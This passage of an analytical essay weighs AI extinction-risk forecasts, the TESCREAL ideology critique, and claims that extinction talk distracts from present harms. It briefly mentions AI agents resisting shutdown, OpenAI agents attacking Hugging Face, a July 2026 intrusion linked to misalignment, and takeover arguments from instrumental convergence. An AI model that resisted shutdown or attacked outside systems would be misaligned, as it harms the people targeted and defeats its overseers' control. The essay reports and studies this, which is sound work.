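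In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement by using language models to break down what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When the models compared the opposing arguments, the differences lay mainly in forecasts and in beliefs about causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, as they do with spam, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require software that never has a bug.

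Despite their apparent conflict, this finding and Torres's emphasis on values concern different questions. Podcast guests who argue about whether a catastrophe will happen naturally talk about causes. Values matter more when people ask how much to sacrifice to prevent it, or whether losing future generations makes it worse. Guests also left their value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the models had to infer many of them. Koçak and colleagues had two human coders check the extracted arguments of thirty speakers, but guests on one technology podcast may not argue as philosophers or politicians do.

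### What a good record shows

Superforecasters have earned some trust by predicting other events accurately. Election forecasters get a result every few years and can learn from their mistakes. Nobody can practice predicting human extinction this way, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster could have an excellent record and still greatly exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, one who always knows the true probability of an event and one who is just as good but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in 100, and by less than a percentage point. We would need about a hundred million predictions under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95%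 sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

This is a good argument against trusting a general track record, but they go too far in calling such exaggeration undetectable. If someone gave a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events, we would expect about three to happen if the forecasts were accurate. The chance that none would happen is about 5%, so if none did, that would strongly suggest the forecaster was setting probabilities too high. A tournament could test this with questions about unlikely events. The results would show how well people forecast rare events in general, but not whether they understand AI.

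Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Waiting to see whether extinction happens would do little to test a forecast of it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the probability they should give to the higher figure falls only from 50% to 47%. Khlaaf's standard is therefore hard to meet for the forecast as a whole, but people can test some of the claims behind it, such as whether AI agents resist shutdown.

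Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and experts have often underestimated its speed. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. If mathematicians confirm even some of the more important results, that forecast was wrong by almost two decades.

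The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

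Faster progress than experts expected bears directly on only one of Carlsmith's premises, that people can build the relevant systems by 2070. Raising the probability of that premise from 65% to 100% takes his total from about 5% to about 8%. The rest of his estimate depends on whether the systems would be misaligned and whether people could stop them. People who fear a catastrophe could take the experts' error about speed as a sign that they underestimate the risk of extinction too, but someone can underestimate how fast a technology will develop and still overestimate its dangers. Faster progress could also make the other premises more likely by leaving less time for safety research, but this needs a separate argument.

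Even short-range forecasts need careful wording. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The forecasters' combined answer was 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with it because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, a definition they thought too weak to matter for policy. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the institute's panel, similarly complained that its summary had misreported the answers about slow and rapid progress. The summary gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, a figure that is useful only if readers know exactly what question the experts were answering.

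### Deciding without a reliable number

An official who refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to regulate AI, and doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small enough or the available measures are bad enough. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of Metaculus, argues that giving numbers makes people accountable, because others can later see who was right about AI progress, and that numbers can complement scenarios and verbal predictions. "A serious risk" could mean one chance in three to one reader and one in 10,000 to another.

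Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the existential risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Commenting on their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts were so unreliable, and whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. They could answer, as they do in a note, that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That would justify asking for better evidence before imposing restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions would increase the risk.

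A comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests a more practical approach, which is to first work out how high the risk would have to be to change what we should do. By the regulators' standard of $10 million per American death prevented, a $10 billion programme of testing and monitoring that removed a tenth of the danger would be worth its cost if the chance of everyone dying were above about one in 34,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is more than 100 times higher, so the government could go ahead with the programme without deciding whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were right.

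A halt to AI development that cost $10 trillion and halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above about 0.6%. That threshold is higher than the superforecasters' median but lower than the AI experts' 3%, so the choice would depend on a disagreement between the two groups that months of argument failed to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning therefore applies most strongly to the most expensive measures.

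The calculation also requires an estimate of how much each measure would reduce the danger, which surveys of the overall risk don't provide. One of the essay's readers pointed out that such forecasts are unclear about what people will do in response. If we were certain to deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of its killing us would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. Likewise, one researcher may give AI a 2% chance of causing catastrophe because she expects strict regulation, while another gives 10% because he expects none. They might agree completely about what would happen with and without regulation.

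*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes another method, which addresses the problem that nobody can assign a probability to the many possible AI disasters that nobody has yet imagined. One group would write detailed accounts of disasters, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The two groups would repeat the process, gradually reducing the number of disasters that remain unimagined.

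Insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A US federal programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a given wind speed and direction. If underwriters thought an AI disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $50 billion, it would add $50 million to the expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the people who invent a disaster do not also decide how likely it is. This matters because a detailed story often feels more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told.

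The method is better suited to an AI-assisted cyberattack or a release of dangerous germs than to a takeover by a superintelligence. Underwriters know how radioactive dust spreads and what buildings in Atlanta cost, but they have no comparable knowledge of a machine that nobody has built. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove this deeper uncertainty. An underwriter's probability for a takeover would still be a judgement, but it would apply to a specific chain of events, and others could examine each step.

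## Historical evidence for the charge of ideology

People who disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe may still have learned to think about it from the same few writers. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024), Gebru and Torres trace both the ambition to build AGI and the fear of it to seven related movements with roots in eugenics. According to Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), their evidence came from writings by leading figures, journalists' reports on projects and money, and scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism.

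The table defines the seven movements and gives one document that the paper cites for each. The selection comes from an online digest of the paper, Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*.

| Movement | Central idea | A document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically, perhaps until they become "posthuman" | A 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word |
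| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with the help of free markets | Max More's definition of "extropy", 1998 |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon bring a sudden break in history | Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 |
| Cosmism | People and their artificial descendants should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
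| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this above all to AI | The welcome page of the blog LessWrong, 2019 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good | Carla Cremer's account of a scheme for scoring people, 2023 |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism, 2019 |

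### What the movements are supposed to share

Gebru and Torres begin with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that careful marriages over several generations could produce a more gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted people they judged fit to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. California sterilised people by force from 1909 to 1979. Julian Huxley wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say that a second wave of eugenics began around 1990, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. They say the TESCREAL movements exemplify this second wave.

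The movements also share members. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, while Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Gebru and Torres think that the main shared value is intelligence and that old prejudices came with it. They cite 1996 messages on an Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and later expressions of support for Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*. They also cite Cremer, a former effective altruist, who reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people. Under this system, a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only candidates with an IQ above 120 gained them. The system also rated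 people who worked on AI above those who worked on poverty or climate change.

Finally, the movements share a vision of two possible futures. In one, AGI abolishes disease and death, and posthumans settle the galaxy. In the other, a misaligned AGI kills everyone. Gebru and Torres compare these futures to paradise and apocalypse in religion.

### AGI and the word "safety"

Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI continues the eugenicists' search for a superior being. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system without knowing what it is for. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, whereas Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who edited the first book on AGI, describe a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Gebru and Torres contrast such undefined systems with those built for a specific use, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods.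 One of their examples of an undefined system is Galactica, a Meta model meant to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made it produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

They think talk of "safety" hides this problem. A company that claims to protect humanity from a future AGI can call itself a safety organisation while selling products that nobody has tested adequately.

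The strength of the testing argument does not depend on the history of who invented AGI. The argument is partly right, because nobody can check in advance everything a general system might do, but engineers can still test such a system for particular dangers. OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but it was later able to build a test for that kind of behaviour. A company's misuse of the word "safety" is evidence about the company. It does not show that the risks are unreal, just as burglary is a real risk even though alarm firms profit from the fear of it and some exaggerate it.

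### Eugenics, people and money

The link between eugenics and transhumanism is well documented in Huxley's case, since he promoted both. His link to later movements is weaker. The first organised transhumanists founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, 31 years after his essay, and took only a word and an aspiration from him. Effective altruism's link to him is weaker still. Its founders began with Singer's argument about distant children and with comparisons of charities, neither of which depends on Huxley's ideas.

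The evidence of prejudice in some individuals is direct. Bostrom wrote one of the 1996 messages and apologised for it in 2023. But it would take a survey, not a few quotations, to show how common such attitudes are among the many people who joined these movements later. Gebru and Torres also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper for listing "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, as an existential risk. That example is weaker in context, because Bostrom added that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution was too slow for the effect to matter.

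Transhumanists often reply that they would leave enhancement to individual choice. This removes coercion, the worst feature of California's programme, but it does not answer the charge of prejudice, since people can also express prejudice through free choices.

The evidence that the movements share people is strong for their leaders. Globaia names 18 leading figures across the seven movements, five of whom appear under more than one: Bostrom under four, Yudkowsky under three, and More, MacAskill and Ord under two each. The list is simplified, since Goertzel appears only under cosmism although he also took part in Extropianism. The list suggests several groups linked by a few unusually well-connected people.

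Ordinary members may have much less in common. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that she had met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

Financial records also support the account. The investor Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. He, Tallinn and Elon Musk were also early investors in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud.

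These sums mattered when the companies were young, but they are small compared with the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly invested in OpenAI in 2023. Accepting someone's money also doesn't mean sharing their beliefs. Ahmed said some computer science professors who received money from Bankman-Fried's fund thought of it as just another grant.

### Whether they share a doctrine

The first four movements share much of their doctrine, since all of them look forward to posthuman beings. The other three do not require that hope. Someone can give a tenth of her income to malaria charities because the evidence favours them, while thinking that uploading minds to computers is nonsense. Some of the doctrines also conflict. Extropians wanted free individuals and markets to steer the future and thought pessimism was self-fulfilling, whereas Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, now wants an international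 treaty to stop AI research.

This is the main complaint in Ozy Brennan's essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice how much the two parties agree on, such as voting and free speech, and might need a term like "liberal democracy" to understand either.

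Brennan argues that Torres mistakenly treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist may accept the argument about dangerous AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also thinks Torres takes thought experiments too literally. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Moral philosophers often discuss such cases, and nobody will ever have to make that choice. Most people who worry about dangerous AI expect it within decades, so they are not relying on a one-in-a-billion chance.

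Brennan goes too far in saying that the disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Two people could agree about every probability and still press different buttons in Torres's example, which weighs a million living people against trillions of future people.

Brennan also turns the charge of utopianism on Torres, who in 2021 proposed slowing or completely halting technological innovation and elsewhere called for an end to economic growth. Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies and people on ventilators, who depend on the technology that growth pays for. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue in which the TESCREAL paper appeared, told Hendrix that nobody in it was saying people should stop building technology. That fairly describes the 2024 paper, which recommends AI with defined uses, but it doesn't address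 the earlier Torres essays that Brennan quotes.

In the paper, Gebru and Torres partly answer the complaint about lumping people together by saying that these ideologies drive the AGI race even though not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to them. When the philosopher Seth Lazar called their account highly polemical and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI, Torres replied that being polemical was "in the eye of the beholder" but did not answer the point about history.

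The paper received only limited outside review before publication. Hendrix's guests said that contributors to the special issue had reviewed one another's work. Burrell's co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said earlier reviewers had complained that papers of this kind generalised too much about people, which he saw as pressure not to criticise the field. Later writing that repeats the history adds little support unless it rechecks the documents. For example, *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, relies on Gebru and Torres for its account of the field's roots.

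### A family dispute

In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home. Religion News Service said the attack had raised tensions between "doomers", who fear AI, and accelerationists, who want to build it faster, but reported that Torres sees their divisions as "ultimately familial". Torres had made a similar claim in 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which traces both camps to common origins. After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman later that year, Torres applied the idea to the rift between effective altruists and accelerationists in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

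On this view, accelerationists and doomers both want the posthuman future but disagree about how to reach it safely. Accelerationists think AGI will bring it and that people will die if it is delayed. Doomers think AGI will probably kill everyone unless someone first learns to align it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* fits this description, since he warned that doom was the default outcome but still wanted people to build an aligned machine. So does Musk, who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and founded his own AI company, xAI, about three months later. *Whose Safety?* similarly observes that fear of an apocalypse has not stopped believers from developing AGI, and spurs them to build it first.

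The family comparison explains why people can move easily between the camps, and why neither pays much attention to critics who don't want a posthuman future at all. But the camps can still disagree about what matters most. A government deciding whether to halt AI development for twenty years would learn very little from knowing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both hope to settle the stars. The comparison also leaves out people who fear AI but belong to neither camp.

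### Whether the ideology started the race

Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies, and that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement". Torres repeats the claim in a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, and dates the movement to the early 1990s and its influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015.

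The evidence is good for DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to the editors of the 2007 book. Another founder, Demis Hassabis, secured Thiel's investment after the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's founders included Musk, whom Bostrom's book had influenced. In these cases, people encountered the ideas before they started or funded the companies, which is necessary for the ideas to have been a cause.

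Torres also claims that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now", which is much harder to show. The scientists who proposed the first AI workshop in 1955 already wanted machines capable of the most advanced human thought, and Good described an intelligence explosion more than twenty years before the Extropy Institute existed. The ambition therefore predates the movement, although the movement may have sustained it when most researchers had given up on it. After ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, investors had an obvious reason to fund AI even if they had never heard of cosmism.

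One test would be whether anyone pursued AGI in a country the movement had not influenced. China is a poor candidate because its companies could copy a goal that American ones had already made famous, and Hendrix suggested that Silicon Valley had shaped the Chinese vision too. The documents support the claim that the movement helped found particular companies, but they can't show that nobody else would have started the race.

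### Replacing humanity

In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* (2025), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If superintelligent machines replaced us, our extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres says that when Silicon Valley's TESCREALists promise to prevent "human extinction," they mean only final extinction, which misleads listeners who take this as a promise that our species will survive.

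The evidence is a series of quotations, some much stronger than others. Derek Shiller wrote that "we should engineer our extinction" so that artificial creatures could use the planet's resources to live better lives. This is clearly pro-extinctionist, but it comes from one philosopher's academic argument, which assumes that people will be able to give such creatures any traits they want.

In a 2017 book, the physicist Max Tegmark summarised an argument that Google's co-founder Larry Page had made at a party, that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Torres quotes Tegmark's wording as Page's own. Tegmark adds that Page accused Musk of being "specieist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. The story is decent evidence about Page, a very powerful man, but it suggests that Musk took humanity's side.

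The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Vox that many AI researchers in Palo Alto believe "it would be good to wipe out people". If accurate, this is the most alarming of the quotations, because it concerns the people building the systems. But it is one man's report of what unnamed others think, and it doesn't indicate how many of them hold this view.

Two of the other writers Torres discusses do not call for extinction. Goertzel suggests that "legacy humans" could continue to live alongside posthumans. Ord writes that reaching our potential would probably involve being "transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres calls this position extinction neutralism, meaning indifference to whether our species survives once posthumans arrive. Torres argues that it amounts to pro-extinctionism in practice, because posthumans would have good reason to get rid of us if they could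 make better use of the resources we consume.

This is very close to the argument from instrumental convergence, which Torres doubts when it concerns an AI takeover. Thorstad's objection applies here too. Posthumans might find our resources useful but still leave us alone because they cared about us or respected our rights.

In November 2025, Torres argued in the Jacobin article *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally* that many technology leaders envision digital posthumans replacing biological people and regard this as progress. Thiel had given critics some support that June, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure and Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. In July 2026, Torres wrote in The Nation about the "merge" of humans with machines, which is harder to classify because people who merged might think of themselves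 as having survived. Altman wrote in 2017 that humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a successful way to merge. He presented the merge as a way to avoid replacement, whereas for Torres it could be another way of losing our species.

The quotations show that some influential people would welcome artificial successors, or would not much mind them. Supporting Torres's claim that nearly all TESCREALists fall somewhere between neutralism and pro-extinctionism would require evidence from ordinary members, such as a survey asking whether they want biological humans to survive alongside any successors.

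### When a belief's origin counts against it

Galton's work on heredity also gave statisticians correlation and regression. Researchers who measure whether an algorithm discriminates against Black applicants use tools that descend from eugenics more directly than effective altruism does. That origin is not a reason to reject their results, because anyone can check the mathematics.

A genealogical argument against a belief succeeds only if people would hold that belief whatever the facts were. For example, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees will be right on some days, but someone who discovers that it is stuck should stop relying on it.

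Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then learn that a group is convinced it will. If they would be convinced whether or not the danger is real, you should stay at 10%, even if the group has a million members. If their conviction is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, you should raise your estimate to 25%.

Some critics also attribute worry about extinction to people's social position. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, reports the suggestion that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them unless it harms everyone. This may explain why wealthy people pay more attention to extinction than to biased software. They may therefore be neglecting other people's problems, but this does not show that they are wrong about the risk of extinction.

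The condition gives a mixed result when applied to the original believers. Yudkowsky, who once predicted that the Singularity would come in 2025, was warning about superintelligence long before anyone had built a modern language model, so his fear cannot have begun with how such models behave. If he would be just as certain of disaster whether they behaved well or badly, his certainty is not evidence about the models. But his arguments do not depend on his certainty, and other people can assess them.

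### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it. Those who appear in Gebru and Torres's history include Altman, Hassabis, Legg and Tallinn. Open Philanthropy, which is also part of that history, had awarded the Center $5.16 million, according to Globaia.

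Other signatories fit the account badly. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had expected human-level AI to be decades away, but both said in 2023 that the performance of language models had changed their minds. Transhumanism is also an unlikely explanation for the concern of Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who signed and who had written a book in 2003 opposing human genetic enhancement.

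These people had contact with the movement. Bengio had signed the pause letter two months earlier, and its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, is one of the groups in the bundle. The movement may well have given him and others the hypothesis that AI could cause extinction. But the genealogical argument requires that they would have believed it regardless of the facts, and Hinton and Bengio began to treat the danger as urgent only after they saw something that surprised them.

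Hinton and Bengio were surprised by how capable the systems had become, but this is better evidence of when powerful AI will arrive than of whether people can control it. Their views on control rest on the same kinds of arguments as everyone else's, though they understand the technology better than most.

A signature is also poor evidence of exactly what someone believes. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and wrote a few days later that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. By signing, he meant that AI deserved serious attention, as pandemics and nuclear war do. Counting names therefore reveals little about how likely extinction is, especially since the organisers chose whom to approach. The statement does show that people can become concerned about AI without sharing the ideology.

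### The same test for critics

Historical parallels and personal history can also be cited against the critics, but they don't refute the criticism. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly everything Gebru and Torres say about TESCREAL echoes religious and political debates from the first half of the twentieth century about determinism and the coming of a Christian golden age. One could also suggest that Torres sees the Rapture everywhere because of an evangelical childhood. But whether Kurzweil's predictions resemble a religious prophecy doesn't depend on who notices the resemblance.

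It is more useful to ask whether anything could change the critics' minds. Torres has changed position on transhumanism twice and became more doubtful about dangerous AI between 2022 and 2023, so their views are not fixed. But the charge of pro-extinctionism is close to unfalsifiable. If a longtermist says that our species should give way to machines, Torres calls this pro-extinctionism. If another says that humanity must survive, Torres replies that this means only avoiding final extinction. If a third says nothing about *Homo sapiens*, Torres calls this extinction neutralism. Torres could avoid this by saying what would count against the charge, such as a longtermist's support for laws guaranteeing biological humans a permanent place in the future.

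People who dismiss the danger can have motives as strong as any ideology. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would lose money if governments slowed them down, so he has a reason to call AI beneficial whether or not it is. His assurance is worth very little as evidence, but his arguments, like Yudkowsky's, still need an answer.

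## Effects on attention, funding and policy

Even a well-founded warning can do harm if it makes people neglect other problems. Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination by hiring software, exploitation of low-paid workers who label training data, and concentration of power in a few companies. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

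The distraction claim combines three hypotheses: that talk of extinction reduces public concern about present harms, that it diverts money from them, and that it leads governments to regulate the wrong things. Any one could be true without the others. Testing each requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if people had talked less about extinction. For example, a charity that fights biased software might double its income but still have lost donors who would have tripled it.

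### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first hypothesis through three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. The other participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on existential risks, all on immediate risks, or all on AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

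Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the first and third studies, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in the third study still considered more likely than existential ones.

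The second study did find some evidence of distraction, as the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found no such drop, but it included only Americans, so it couldn't show whether Britons react differently. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings, though the experiments are good evidence against a large effect.

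News coverage doesn't seem to focus on extinction either. The 2025 study *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found that news media emphasize tangible harms, such as misinformation, more than researchers do.

The survey evidence doesn't settle what happens to budgets or laws. Someone answering a survey can rate both dangers as very serious, but a foundation with a fixed budget has less to spend on one if it gives more to the other. A small number of donors and legislators also make most of the decisions, and a survey of the public could easily miss a change in their priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves questions about funding and regulation open.

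### Whether one concern crowds out another

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws on articles and blog posts to reconstruct the wider claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. According to this argument, it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, encouraging companies to frame discussion around the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist.

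For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing down the dangers, as tobacco companies did. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. Google, for instance, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

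These are fair objections to the causal account, but a critic doesn't need all four effects, because any one of them might distract people. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on signs that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, but these don't show how much it would have grown otherwise. They accept that there may be trade-offs, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

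Work on one kind of harm can also help with the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present AI harms may worsen other existential risks. For example, if AI-generated rumours made it harder for governments to cooperate during a pandemic, reducing misinformation would protect people now and lower the risk of a much larger disaster.

### Money

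Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the priorities of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously but want more work on violations of fundamental rights, on what chatbots tell voters, and on the conditions of workers who train AI. They say longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources".

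Their main figure is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, taken from a 2023 overview on an internet forum. They give no comparable total for work on present harms. They also looked at job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and saw fewer research posts on societal impacts than on speculative dangers, but a company's vacancies at one moment are a poor guide to its budget. They report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. That is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that the adviser changed any decision.

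In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes the stronger claim that the existential-risk thesis works mainly as an ideological distraction. He separates observable risks, such as job losses and concentrated computing power, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. He says that confusing the two diverts funding, helps dominant companies escape antitrust and privacy rules, and persuades people to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

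As an example of misallocation, he cites a chart in which annual spending on AI research and development rises from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on a standard test shrink. But most of that money goes to building AI rather than preventing extinction, so the chart doesn't show that safety research diverts resources from work on present harms. He also wrote before the July 2026 intrusion, which made it harder to treat all dangerous misalignment as speculative.

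AlgorithmWatch and El Louadi both give good reasons to work on present harms. Those reasons would be just as good if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, so they are not evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

Thorstad writes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million in 2024, but that is the year of the press report he cites. The donation was made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments have since begun funding work on existential risk too. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which Canada's AI safety institute, companies and philanthropists also back.

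Even a complete list of grants would not show who lost funding because of them. If a donor gives AI safety $1 million that would otherwise have bought bednets, people at risk of malaria lose out, not people harmed by biased software. Such a case is closer to Torres's original complaint about longtermism than to the claim that one AI issue crowds out another.

### Who ranks the risks

Donors can also influence which dangers researchers take seriously. Carla Zoe Cremer, who later described the scheme for scoring effective altruists, and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that existential-risk studies lacked a sound and safe method. Both were insiders, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

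In a revised version of their earlier work, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that researchers in a small, like-minded field choose the definitions and values used to rank risks that affect everyone. They call the field's dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism.

Cremer and Kemp's argument starts with the definition of existential risk. To say that an event would destroy humanity's potential, someone has to decide what that potential is. Many people would object to Bostrom's definition, which puts a contented world that never becomes posthuman in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know whether our potential is safe until we know what it is.

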